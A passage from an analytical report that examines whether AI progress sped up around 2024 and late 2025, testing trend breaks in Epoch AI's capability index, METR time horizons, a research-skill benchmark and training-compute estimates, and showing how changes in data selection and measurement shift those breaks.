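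Epoch AI left smooth alternatives for later work (it has since compared eight curves, which a later section covers). A simple one is a quadratic, which, fitted to the same 17 points, has a slope that rises steadily from 6 points a year at the start to 16 at the end. Its squared residuals sum to about 180, which gives a BIC of 48.6, between the line's 50.4 and the hinge's 47.0. The hinge's lead of 1.6 is weak evidence that growth changed at a particular moment rather than over several years, and it depends on counting the break date as only one parameter. If the date counts as three, the quadratic has the lowest BIC.

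### METR's time horizons

METR had suggested a change of pace earlier. In 2025 Kwa and colleagues reported that o3 lay above the long-run trend (p = 0.006), and that models from 2024 alone implied a doubling time of 143 days, against 207 for the whole series. They put little confidence in the faster trend because it rested on only seven frontier models. The p-value of 0.006 also depends on assumptions about the distribution of the errors, since ranking o3's residual against those of the 11 or so earlier frontier models could not give a p-value below about 0.08.

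Once later models had added more data, an independent analyst fitted a hinge to the logarithm of METR's frontier horizons, and it had a lower BIC than a single line. A commenter with long experience of hinge models replied that hinge locations are rarely robust. The analyst then refitted the hinge thousands of times, each time leaving out a random 20% of the AI models. The median break date was late April 2024, and half of the dates fell between late February and early May. The 5th percentile was the start of 2023, and the 95th was mid-May 2024, when GPT-4o came out.

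These dates cluster more tightly than Epoch AI's, but the method makes them look more certain than they are, because any two samples that each keep 80% of the models share most of their points. For a simple average, the spread across such samples is only half the true standard error.

In another informal comparison, a hinge also had a better AIC than a quadratic fit to the logarithm of the horizon. The hinge's break fell in March 2024 for the 50% horizon and in April 2024 for the 80% horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time.

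Epoch AI's fit to the METR data found a 40% acceleration in October 2024, about six months later. Much of the gap probably comes from differences in the release dates. METR dates GPT-4o to May 2024 and its GPT-3.5 model to March 2022. Epoch AI's table includes only the November 2024 version of GPT-4o and dates the GPT-3.5 model to September 2023. With those later dates, neither model beat the models released before it, so both drop out of the frontier.

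*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) lists 15 state-of-the-art models with METR's dates. Combining this list with the horizons in Epoch AI's table moves the best hinge back to May 2024. The doubling time falls there from about 220 days to about 140, and F is about 13. The hinge is better by 5.6 BIC points if its date counts as one parameter, and the two fits tie if it counts as three. The acceleration is present with either set of dates, but the choice of dates for a few old models moves the estimated break by about five months.

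Nguyen and Fithian found that task difficulty for AI barely rises between task lengths of 2 and 30 minutes, which could explain some of the speed-up. The best models crossed most of that range between March 2023, when GPT-4 had a horizon of about 5 minutes, and October 2024, when the updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached about 30. Growth did not slow afterwards, which suggests that this is not the whole explanation. The horizon rose from 39 minutes for o1 in December 2024 to 289 for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, doubling about every four months, although the last estimate is very uncertain.

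Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's ability directly, without converting it into human time. After rescaling, these estimates nearly match METR's original log horizons. A bend in METR's chart should therefore still mostly appear on a scale that does not assume a steady relation between task length and difficulty.

Recent growth was still faster after METR switched to a larger task suite. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites doubling times on that suite of 196 days for 2019–2025 and 131 days since 2023.

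ECI and METR both show a break in 2024, which is some evidence that the break is not an artifact of either set of tasks. This evidence is weaker than two independent findings would be, because many of the same models define both frontiers. A pause between releases, or one unusually strong model, would bend both trend lines at the same time.

### A second break, in research skill

The most careful break test on AI data so far, in *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), concerns the narrower ability of designing experiments and interpreting the results. The benchmark has eight open-ended problems in AI research. The model under test decides which experiments to run, and a separate coding agent, the same for every model, carries them out. Each attempt gets 40 hours of computing on one H100, a high-end AI chip. The baseline for each problem is the best attempt from a group of 24 human experts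 recruited for the study.

Two multipliers compare the model's results with the expert's. The compute multiplier compares how much computing each needs to reach the same score. If the expert takes 40 hours and the model takes 20, the multiplier is 2. The performance multiplier compares final scores regardless of speed, on a scale where a deliberately weak solution gets 0 and the expert gets 1.

The trend covers 17 frontier models, from GPT-4 in June 2023 to Claude Opus 5.5. Jaffe and Sherburn tried a break at every release date that left at least three models on each side. For each date, they fitted separate lines to the logarithm of the multiplier before and after the break, and they took the largest F-statistic across all the dates. They compared it with the largest F-statistics from the same search on 3,000 artificial series, which they built by adding resampled residuals to the single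 line fitted without a break.

| Measure | Largest F | p-value | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute multiplier | 26.5 | Below 0.001 | 14.0 months before the break, 3.0 after |
| Performance multiplier | 7.2 | 0.12 | 14.6 months throughout |

Both searches peaked at 11 December 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5.2. The F of 7.2 in the second row would pass Kurozumi's long-sample threshold for a change in level and slope, which is 6.4 on this scale. In simulations of a 17-point series, however, a search reaches 7.2 by chance about one time in eight.

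The break in the compute multiplier is much clearer than the one in ECI. Its F-statistic is far above any plausible threshold, and fitting two lines instead of one raises R² from 0.82 to 0.96. The 95% interval for the new doubling time is 1.7 to 5.0 months. This interval includes uncertainty about the break's date, because Jaffe and Sherburn chose the break again in each of 1,000 resamples of the tasks and runs. The break fell on GPT-5.2 in 48% of the resamples and on GPT-5.4 in another 20%.

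Fitting separate lines before and after the break allows a jump between them, and the data contain one. GPT-5.2 had a compute multiplier of 0.28, against 0.12 for Claude Opus 4.5, released seventeen days earlier. But the faster growth doesn't depend on this jump. When Jaffe and Sherburn forced the lines to meet, the median doubling time after the break was 2.5 months. They also varied the tasks, the models and the way they chained old and new models together. At least 91% of resamples still showed a significant break in every variation except the one that left out the two newest models, where 82% did.

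The early trend is uncertain because only six of the 17 models came out before GPT-5.2, and the interval for their doubling time runs from 6.6 to 54 months. A 2024 break is also unlikely to be found in these data. GPT-4 and GPT-4o are the only models in the fit from before December 2024, so the rule requiring three models on each side of a break excludes April 2024.

The two measures probably behave differently because scores improve slowly towards the end of a long run, so a slightly better researcher can reach the expert's final score in far less time. Between Claude Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.5, the performance multiplier rose by 13%, from 1.01 to 1.14, while the compute multiplier rose 2.7-fold, from 0.84 to 2.30. A forecaster who wants to know how much a laboratory can do with its computing power needs the compute multiplier, and one who wants to know how good the final results are needs the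 performance multiplier. A moderate change in performance growth could easily go undetected in a series this short, so the p-value of 0.12 is not evidence that growth stayed constant.

Faster general progress alone cannot explain the December break. When Jaffe and Sherburn plotted the compute multiplier against ECI instead of time, they found a break at the same model (p = 0.003). The multiplier doubled with every 15.7 points of ECI before GPT-5.2 and with every 4.6 points afterwards. If models had only gained ECI points faster, the multiplier would have kept doubling with every 15.7 points.

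### What the dates say about causes

The usual explanation for the 2024 break is reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. This training relies largely on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Epoch AI notes that the acceleration roughly coincides with the rise of these models and with growing use of reinforcement learning. Ho and colleagues point out that, in their data, every model that advanced the frontier after October 2024 was a reasoning model.

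Reasoning models seem to have arrived slightly too late to explain the break in ECI. OpenAI released the first of them, o1-preview, on 12 September 2024, five months after the best-fitting break date and just outside Epoch AI's 90% interval. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out between those two dates and appear to belong to the faster METR trend, although neither is a reasoning model.

But the data only weakly favor a break in April over one in September. Moving the ECI hinge to the release of o1-preview raises the sum of squared residuals (S) from 138 to 159, which adds 2.4 to n × ln(S/n). September therefore stays inside the 90% interval, which by the usual likelihood rule contains every date that adds less than 2.7. For time horizons, the same move adds 2.0 on METR's dates. The case for an earlier start in ECI also depends heavily on one model. Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in May 2024, eleven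 days after GPT-4o, scored 4 points higher, but the interval for its score is 125 to 134.

Reinforcement learning could have sped up progress before any developer sold a reasoning model. Some observers suspect that Anthropic used it to train Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was unusually strong at software engineering. Developers rarely publish such details, so this is hard to check. The older form of reinforcement learning, which trains models on human ratings of their answers, is unlikely to explain a break in 2024, because OpenAI had already used it for InstructGPT in January 2022.

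The scores of models without built-in reasoning are more informative than the break date. In April 2025 the best of these models in Epoch AI's data was Grok 3, with an ECI of 138.7, which is 11.5 points above GPT-4 Turbo, the frontier model of a year earlier. The reasoning model o3 came out a week after Grok 3 and scored 19.5 points above GPT-4 Turbo. Both gains are somewhat inflated because GPT-4 Turbo was about 2 points below the hinge fit. Allowing for that, progress without reasoning was close to the old pace of 8.3 points a year, and most of the speed-up came with the reasoning models.

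This comparison is also biased, because by 2025 the leading developers were putting much of their effort into reasoning models. Grok 3's performance may therefore understate what they could have achieved without reasoning. Separate METR trends for reasoning and other models have the same problem. Nearly all the reasoning models are also the newest ones, so any other change that began in late 2024 would produce the same split.

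Ge and colleagues model the time horizon as the product of two S-shaped curves, one for the underlying language model and one for reasoning, which applies only to reasoning models. Each technology grows quickly at first and then levels off. If a new one arrives as the old one slows, the product can keep growing at a rate that looks exponential. In their fit, growth from the underlying models peaked in November 2024, and growth from reasoning was due to peak in June 2026.

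On this account, the faster growth after 2024 would last only as long as reasoning kept improving, unless another technology took over. The evidence for those dates is thin. Ge and colleagues fitted at least seven parameters to data from 15 AI models, and they measured the fit in minutes rather than on a log scale, so the few longest horizons dominate the result. They present their model as a plausible alternative, not a forecast.

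Their simpler fit, a single S-curve, soon conflicted with new data. It put the point of fastest growth in June 2025, when the longest horizons were around 100 minutes. An S-curve levels off at twice its height at that point, so the fit implied a ceiling of roughly 200 minutes. Even the lower end of METR's later interval for Claude Opus 4.6 was 5 hours, or 300 minutes.

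## Breaks found in training compute

Training compute has a much longer record than ECI or the time horizon, and analysts have put breaks in it at 2010, 2012, 2015, 2018 and 2020. Some of these dates mark the same event, because the analysts worked from overlapping lists of AI models and the break moved when they changed which models to include.

### Estimates from 2018 to 2026

*AI and compute* (OpenAI, 2018) estimated the compute used to train 15 well-known systems that were large for their time, and found that it had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. It grew more than 300,000-fold between AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, and AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing system from 2017. Doubling every two years would have given a sevenfold increase. A 2019 addendum extended the data back to 1959 and found that compute had doubled about every two years before 2012, roughly in line with Moore's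 law.

Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, collected data on 123 milestone systems from 1952 to 2022. In their data, training compute doubled every 21.3 months until 2010, with a 95% interval of 17.0 to 29.3. From 2010 it doubled every 5.7 months (4.3 to 9.0) for what they call regular-scale models. They fitted a separate line to 16 large-scale models, starting with AlphaGo in late 2015. That line is about a hundred times higher than the regular-scale one, with compute doubling every 9.9 months (7.7 to 17.1).

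By May 2024, Epoch AI had 333 compute estimates for notable models since 2010, compared with 98 in the 2022 paper. It recommended summarizing recent growth as a factor of 4 to 5 per year. In September 2025, Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* put growth for notable models at a factor of 4.4 per year. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* gave a factor of 5 per year for frontier language models since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4 to 6.

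| Source | Models | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, addendum | Well-known results | 1959–2012 | 1.4× | 2 years |
| OpenAI | Large, well-known results | 2012–2018 | 11.5× | 3.4 months |
| Sevilla and colleagues | All milestone models | 1952–2010 | 1.5× | 21.3 months |
| Sevilla and colleagues | Regular-scale | 2010–2022 | 4.3× | 5.7 months |
| Sevilla and colleagues | Large-scale | 2015–2022 | 2.3× | 9.9 months |
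| Epoch AI, 2024 | Notable | 2010–2024 | 4.1× | 5.9 months |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | Top ten by compute at release | 2010–2024 | 5.3× | 5.0 months |
| Epoch AI, 2025 | Notable | Since 2010 | 4.4× | 5.6 months |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | Frontier language models | Since 2020 | 5× | 5.2 months |

The speed-up around 2010 is the most secure of these breaks. Although only 19 models predate it, the intervals for the doubling times before and after it are far apart. Its date is much less certain because the data have no jump at that point. Sevilla and colleagues chose 2010 on historical grounds rather than with a break test. By then researchers were already training large models on graphics chips, and a few deep networks had highly competitive results. Moving the break to 2012, the year of AlexNet, changes the earlier doubling time only from 21.3 to 19.6 months and the later one from 5.6 to 5.7. In 2024, Epoch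 AI also raised the possibility that growth accelerated smoothly over the decades.

### One jump, three readings

Around 2016, a few companies began to spend far more on single training runs than earlier trends suggested. The same data fit three descriptions of what followed.

Fitting all the models in Sevilla and colleagues' data together gives a slope change, with compute doubling every 3.7 months from AlexNet to December 2017 and every 4.5 months after that. The record-setting models alone show something closer to a level shift, with a jump around September 2015. Sevilla and colleagues prefer to describe two populations, in which ordinary models carried on as before while a new group appeared that used far more compute.

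A level shift could account for most of OpenAI's 3.4 months. Suppose that compute in the largest runs was doubling every six months, which is 0.6 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) a year, and jumped by two orders of magnitude in September 2015. That is 57% of the way through the 5.25 years from AlexNet to the end of 2017, so the formula for a jump in level gives

added slope = 6 × 0.57 × 0.43 × 2 / 5.25 = 0.56 orders of magnitude a year

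A single line would then rise by 1.16 orders of magnitude a year, a doubling time of 3.1 months, although the underlying pace never changed. This calculation somewhat overstates the effect, because some of the later systems on OpenAI's chart were not especially large.

Fitting one line to all the models can also mislead in the other direction. From AlexNet to early 2022, their training compute doubled every 5.7 months, which is slower than in either part of that period. This is because the first part's fitted line ends at 10²¹ FLOP and the second's starts about twenty times lower, at 5 × 10¹⁹. Developers did not cut their compute by that much; the first line ends too high because the seven large-scale models in that part all date from its last 27 months and tilt the line upwards.

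Leaving out the large-scale models reduces the drop to about fivefold. If the sample is split at 2016 instead of December 2017, the regular-scale trend continues with no drop. The finding that regular-scale models stayed on the same trend therefore depends partly on where the analyst splits the sample.

The evidence for two populations is also weaker than it looks in the chart. Sevilla and colleagues picked out the large-scale models by eye, then set a threshold that reproduced their selection, at 0.76 standard deviations above other models of about the same date. Splitting any set of points this way will produce a higher trend line and a lower one. If the models formed a single normally distributed population, 22% would be above the threshold, and after 2016 the actual share was 20 out of 83, or 24%. They also tried a lower threshold of 0.54, where the share was 39% compared with an expected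 29%, so there may be some clustering among the larger models.

They give two reasons for their preference: the single trend did not extend past 2017, and funding for the largest projects changed drastically. By one estimate, AlphaGo Zero cost $35 million. But they are not confident in the distinction, and name about a dozen models that could reasonably go in either group.

### Which models count

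In 2024, Epoch AI ran the first detailed comparison of breaks across different selections of models. It fitted a single exponential, a hinge, two separate lines and a hyperbolic curve, in which the growth rate rises over time. It compared these fits by BIC, a chi-squared test and cross-validation, and repeated them on 1,000 resamples. Each segment had to contain at least ten models. The table shows the curve with the lowest BIC for each selection.

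| Models | Best curve by BIC | BIC against a single line | Break | Growth per year after the break |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notable | Single line | – | None | 4.1× throughout |
| Top ten by compute | Separate lines | −44.2 | June 2018 | 4.4× |
| Top ten, without AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero | Hinge | −20.9 | January 2018 | 4.2× |
| Notable language models since June 2017 | Single line | – | None | 9.5× throughout |
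| Top ten language models | Separate lines | −15.5 | June 2020 | 6.7× |

Only two systems, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, change the type of break found at the frontier. When they are included, compute seems to jump in 2018 as well as grow more slowly afterward, whereas the data without them show only the slowdown. Epoch AI left them out because most of their compute went into simulating games to produce training data, which is unusual in machine learning. If they stay in and the trend lines before and after the break have to meet, the estimate of later growth falls to 3.3 times a year, because two very high points just before the break make the early line steeper and the later one flatter.

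The slowdown at the frontier remains when they are removed. The BIC gap of 20.9 is also large enough to withstand a harsher penalty for the break date, since three more coefficients would add at most 3 × ln 333, or 17.4. But BIC assumes independent residuals, which is doubtful when the same few companies train most of the largest models. The break date is uncertain, with an interval from October 2016 to August 2019. In 2023, Lohn tested for a slowdown using models within 10% of the compute record. According to Epoch AI, a hinge scored 32 BIC points better in that analysis, with slower growth after about 2017.

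Whether growth appears to have sped up or slowed down can depend on which models are included. Epoch AI found that training compute at the frontier grew 6.9 times a year using only models from before June 2020, and 5.3 times a year with data up to May 2024. Among notable models, the figure rose from 3.2 to 4.1. Frontier growth had therefore slowed, while growth among notable models had, if anything, sped up.

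The number of models counted as the frontier matters much less. Any cut-off from the top 5 to the top 20 gives growth of between 5.2 and 5.4 times a year, and Epoch AI found similar stability when it compared the top 5, 10 and 15 and varied the starting year. Switching to a different kind of definition matters more, as the 2022 paper's threshold of 0.76 standard deviations gives 3.7 times a year on the 2024 data instead of 5.3.

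Language models show how catching up can cause a break. Their training compute started well below the frontier in 2017 and grew faster than that of other models until it reached the frontier around 2020, the year of GPT-3. Growth for the top ten language models then slowed to about 5 times a year in the hinge fit, the version Epoch AI reports. A forecaster who fitted a line to language models alone in 2020 would have projected the catch-up growth rate, which had to end when the models reached the frontier.

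Yearly medians are even more fragile because they depend on which models qualify as notable and have enough disclosed information for an estimate. A change in that mix can look like a boom followed by a stall. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) reports that the median compute of notable models rose 48-fold in 2024 and 1.35-fold in 2025, but frontier compute did not follow that pattern.

OpenAI, by contrast, had read its eras off the graph.

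### What became of the 2018 trend

OpenAI wrote that it would be a mistake to be confident that the 3.4-month doubling wouldn't continue in the short term, but did not forecast that it would last. Less than two months later, Carey (2018) warned in *Interpreting AI compute trends* that experiments growing at that rate would soon become unaffordable.

GPT-4, which came out in March 2023, shows how far the line overshot. AlexNet took about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, so a 300,000-fold increase puts AlphaGo Zero at 1.5 × 10²³ in October 2017. GPT-4 followed 65 months later, and the trend would have given

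1.5 × 10²³ × 2^(65/3.4) ≈ 8.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP

That projection is about 4,000 times Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-4's training compute. The actual increase from AlphaGo Zero to GPT-4 was about 140-fold, or one doubling every nine months.

Much of the error came from ending the series with AlphaGo Zero and its successor AlphaZero, which were far above the other points and made the line much steeper. Lyzhov pointed out in 2021 that GPT-3, the largest model of 2020, had used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero.

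A larger sample would have given a much better prediction of GPT-4's training compute. Epoch AI found growth rates of 3.2 and 6.9 times a year in data from before June 2020. Extending those rates from GPT-3 to March 2023 gives between 8 × 10²⁴ and 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a range that includes the GPT-4 estimate of 2.1 × 10²⁵.

The current trend may also break. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* attributes about a third of the growth since 2020 to longer training runs, and describes runs much longer than a year as unlikely. Once runs stop getting longer, compute growth will slow unless developers expand their hardware even faster.

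### Compute estimated from test scores

Leading developers now rarely publish enough information to calculate a model's training compute. In 2025 Epoch AI listed 33 models that it believed had used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Only nine had high-precision estimates, none from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and eight had no figure. In 2026 Epoch AI still named Grok 4, from July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A gap after a record run could mean that runs stopped growing or that developers stopped disclosing them.

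Epoch AI's *Estimation* explains how the organisation fills some of the gaps. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve of scores against compute, using models whose compute it knows. It then uses the curve to find the compute that would normally produce a given model's score. In the 2025 list, the estimate is the median across benchmarks. When Epoch AI tested this method on models with known compute, the average error was a factor of 2.2, with a 90% range from 1.1 to 5.0.

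Errors of that size matter for individual frontier points. The imputed figure for GPT-4.5 is 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, three times GPT-4's. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* describes GPT-4.5 as a tenfold step up in pre-training, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text. Over the two years between the releases, compute grew 1.8-fold a year by the first figure and 3.2-fold by the second.

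Imputed compute also can't explain benchmark trends, because it is estimated from benchmark scores. In *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, Denain found that accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, rises by about 12 percentage points with each tenfold increase in compute above 10²⁴ FLOP. If better training data raised a model's score by 6 points with no extra compute, the compute estimated from that score would still rise by a factor of √10, or about 3.2. An analyst who then plotted scores against compute would find the model on the trend line and credit the gain to compute.

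If this happened to most models after 2024, the break in capability would produce a matching break in estimated compute, and each would seem to confirm the other. Epoch AI marks imputed values in its database and warns users to exclude those values from such analyses. It also doesn't impute compute for reasoning models such as o1, where the relation between training compute and scores may differ.

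### When training compute leaves out more of the effort

Since GPT-4, the best models have often not been the largest. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that evaluators did not find Grok 4 markedly better than smaller rivals. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that most state-of-the-art models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute. That is growth of at most 1.6 times a year, compared with 5 times a year for the largest training runs. A series of the best models would therefore show compute growth slowing sharply while capability growth sped up.

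The main reason is a change in how developers train models. Until 2024, most language models used about 100 times more compute in pre-training than in post-training, the later stage that includes reinforcement learning. By Epoch AI's own rough estimate, developers could use the new reasoning techniques to get the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training compute.

This shift can produce a break in total compute even if each part grows steadily. Suppose pre-training stays constant and post-training starts at 1% of its size, then grows tenfold every four months, which is one estimate Epoch AI cites. Total compute rises by only 9% in the first four months, but it has doubled after eight months and grown 11-fold after twelve. On a chart, this looks like a flat trend that suddenly rises sharply. Epoch AI doubted that post-training could keep growing so quickly for much more than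 a year, and expected total training compute to return to something like its old trend.

A FLOP of reinforcement learning may also improve a model less than a FLOP spent elsewhere. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Toby Ord uses OpenAI's published results to estimate that it takes 10,000 times more reinforcement learning to match the gain from 100 times more inference, the compute a model uses to answer. Epoch AI replied that the estimate rests on little data and that reinforcement learning has probably become more efficient since. Training compute excludes inference, so a developer can improve a model's results by letting it think for longer without changing its position on a chart of training compute.

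Training compute also leaves out experiments. Epoch AI found that final training runs make up a minority of research and development compute at OpenAI and at two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai. OpenAI's spending on research and development compute grew from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, so Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5, even though its final training run was smaller.

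## Breaks caused by changes in measurement

A series can also break because the way it is measured changed. Evaluators replace tasks, software and formulas as AI models improve, and any replacement can shift the trend line or change its slope. METR's time horizon is the best-documented example, because METR published estimates for the same models before and after a change in measurement.

### METR's new task suite

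In January 2026 METR replaced Time Horizon 1.0, its original method, with Time Horizon 1.1. The update added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, expanding the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and leaving 102 unchanged. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, although METR had timed people on only five of the 31 and estimated how long the others take. METR also moved from Vivaria, its own software for running evaluations, to Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute.

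METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models. Some of the others were no longer available, some would have needed major changes to the software that lets a model use tools, and some had been too far behind the frontier to affect the trend.

| Period | Doubling time, 1.0 | Doubling time, 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 onwards | 196 days | 196 days, with 1.0 estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 |
| 2023 onwards | 165 days | 131 days |
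| 2024 onwards | 109 days | 89 days |

The line from 2023 got steeper because its early points fell and its later ones rose. The last column below gives each change in doublings.

| Model | Horizon in minutes, 1.0 | Horizon in minutes, 1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 5.4 | 3.5 | −0.63 |
| GPT-4, November 2023 | 8.5 | 3.6 | −1.24 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +0.10 |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +0.36 |
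| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +0.23 |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +0.63 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +0.15 |

A least-squares slope is linear in the scores, so the effect of these changes on the trend is the slope of a line fitted to the last column alone, which is 0.55 doublings a year. METR's published figures imply a rise of 0.58, from 2.21 doublings a year to 2.79, so these seven models account for nearly all of the rise. The two versions of GPT-4 would have added 0.40 by themselves, and GPT-5 only 0.07. Most of the apparent acceleration therefore came from lower scores for models that were already more than two years old.

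The same seven changes would add only about 0.05 doublings a year to the slope of a line that starts with GPT-2 in 2019. The effect is small because GPT-4 is near the middle of that longer series, where a point has little influence on the slope, and because the three earliest models keep their old horizons. The stitched line fits slightly less well than the original. The changes also make growth between GPT-3.5 and the first GPT-4 look 0.63 doublings smaller and growth after GPT-4 look faster, a pattern that a real acceleration would also produce.

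The long-run doubling time of 196 days and the recent one of 131 days differ partly because the set of tasks changed. The corresponding growth rates differ by 0.92 doublings a year, but the difference would be 0.34 if the original tasks were used throughout.

METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, and considers the new suite an improvement overall. The new estimate of 131 days is within the old 95% interval of 129 to 211 days. But that interval accounts for drawing an entirely new sample of tasks, and the two suites share most of their tasks, so a shift this large is more notable than it would be if all the tasks were new.

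### Separating tasks from software

METR ran three models with every combination of old and new tasks and old and new software. The table gives their horizons in minutes.

| Model | Old tasks, Vivaria | Old tasks, Inspect | New tasks, Vivaria | New tasks, Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |
| Doublings from GPT-4o to o3 | 3.35 | 3.70 | 4.27 | 4.57 |

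Changing both the tasks and the software added 1.22 doublings to the gap between the time horizons of GPT-4o and o3. Changing only the tasks added about 0.9 doublings and changing only the software added about 0.3, so the tasks account for roughly three quarters of the increase. This agrees with METR's view that the software had a relatively small effect. The split is approximate because METR rounded the new-task horizons to whole minutes, and a minute is a large share of GPT-4o's horizon.

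However, some of the software effect is real. On the old tasks, GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better with Vivaria, perhaps because its prompts and tools suited them. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was longer with Inspect (164 minutes) than with Vivaria (122 minutes), although the intervals for that model are wide.

### Near the top of the scale

Errors that affect every time horizon equally don't change the slope of the trend, but several problems in METR's estimates are worse for the newest models, so they do change it.

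One change corrected a mistake in METR's curve fitting. METR estimates each AI model's horizon and how steeply its success rate falls as tasks get longer. Until March 2026, the calculation penalised steep curves. A strong model succeeds on most of the suite, so its curve is fitted mainly to tasks where its success rate is well above 50%, and a curve that is too shallow then reaches 50% at a longer task length. The penalty therefore lengthened the horizons of strong models, and it tended to shorten those of weak ones. Removing it lowered recent horizons by up to 20%, according to METR's note on its modelling assumptions. A 20% reduction is about a third of a doubling, or about six weeks of progress if horizons double every 131 days.

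The note also tests other reasonable choices, most of which lower recent horizons further.

| Choice | Effect on recent 50% horizons |
|---|---|
| A different curve for success against task length | Up to 35% lower |
| Only tasks that METR has kept private | 40% lower for Claude Opus 4.6; usually within 5–10% for others |
| Treating no task as longer than 8 hours | 10–15% lower |
| Correcting for errors in the human times | Perhaps 30% lower, but anywhere from 0 to 60% is possible |

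The standard curve gives odd results at this end of the scale. It predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but models sometimes fail them, which makes the fitted curve shallower. When METR changed all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the change could only improve its results.

The result for private tasks shows that only a few tasks determine the newest points. Opus 4.6's drop comes almost entirely from excluding RE-Bench, a set of five public tasks in AI research. Opus 4.6 solved four of them far more often than Opus 4.5 had, and in one case went from never succeeding to always succeeding. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them. Without the public tasks, the jump between the two models shrinks from 1.3 doublings to a little over 0.5, assuming Opus 4.5's horizon hardly changes.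 *How to game the METR plot* makes a similar point about the earlier suite, which had only 14 tasks in the range that mattered, so one or two extra successes could lengthen a horizon considerably. It adds that many of those tasks were in cybersecurity and machine learning, which AI companies were already training their models to do.

Opus 4.6's estimate was also twice that of GPT-5.2, which had led only two months earlier. Lee concluded in April 2026 that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration in those months was real or a statistical artifact.

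Uncertainty in the human times affects the trend less than it affects individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried that uncertainty through to the doubling time, which moved by less than 10% in every variation, but counting the attempts in which people failed raised individual horizons by 28–47%. ErnestScribbler could not test whether the people who attempted METR's harder tasks were more skilled. If they were, the estimated lengths of those tasks would be too short, recent horizons would be too low, and the true doubling time would be shorter than METR's.

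METR considers its time-horizon measurements above 16 hours unreliable. In that range, the series could flatten because the task suite has run out of hard tasks, or jump because success on one more task shifts the fitted curve a lot.

In November 2026 METR changed its task suite again. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. AI models are weaker at work that requires judgment. METR's staff, for example, found that none of the evaluations designed by AI models were useful. If a suite gives more weight to such work over time, its trend could slow even if the abilities it measured before kept improving at the same rate.

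### Equal steps on the ECI scale

ECI depends on its instrument in a less visible way. The logistic curve in its formula determines how much capability a given gain in score represents. On a benchmark with α = 1, going from 50% to 73% takes one unit of capability, as does going from 73% to 88% or from 88% to 95%.

Other S-shaped curves give different results. The table compares the logistic curve to the cumulative normal and Cauchy distributions, with the first step counted as 1 in each case.

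| Assumed curve | 50% to 73% | 73% to 88% | 88% to 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Normal | 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Cauchy | 1 | 1.9 | 4.6 |

If a series of models earned these scores in three successive years, its progress would look steady on the logistic scale, slightly slowing on the normal scale and dramatically accelerating on the Cauchy scale. The data can help in choosing between the curves, but several may fit about equally well.

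ECI reduces this problem by combining benchmarks of different difficulty. A model that scores near the maximum on one benchmark often scores in the middle range of a harder one, where the curves differ less. Changing the curve would therefore alter the gaps between models more than the overall shape of the trend.

A more serious assumption is that every benchmark follows the same curve apart from its position and steepness. If capability grows steadily but newer benchmarks have curves of another shape, the difference can show up in the index as a change in the pace of progress. ECI uses only one score per model on each benchmark, which gives little information for checking the shape.

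### A possible common cause in 2024

One critic of both measures argues that a change in measurement could explain why ECI and the time horizon both speed up in 2024. Many new benchmarks appeared around then, mostly in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, where reasoning models are strongest. In ECI's fit, benchmarks from 2024 onwards separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones. If they also made the index favour what the newest models do best, ECI would rise faster than general capability.

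METR's suite also combines separate benchmarks. *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that no existing benchmark was both easy enough for GPT-2 and hard enough for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so METR used three. The easiest has 66 single-step tasks that take people 1 to 30 seconds. Most of the other tasks come from HCAST, a collection of longer software tasks.

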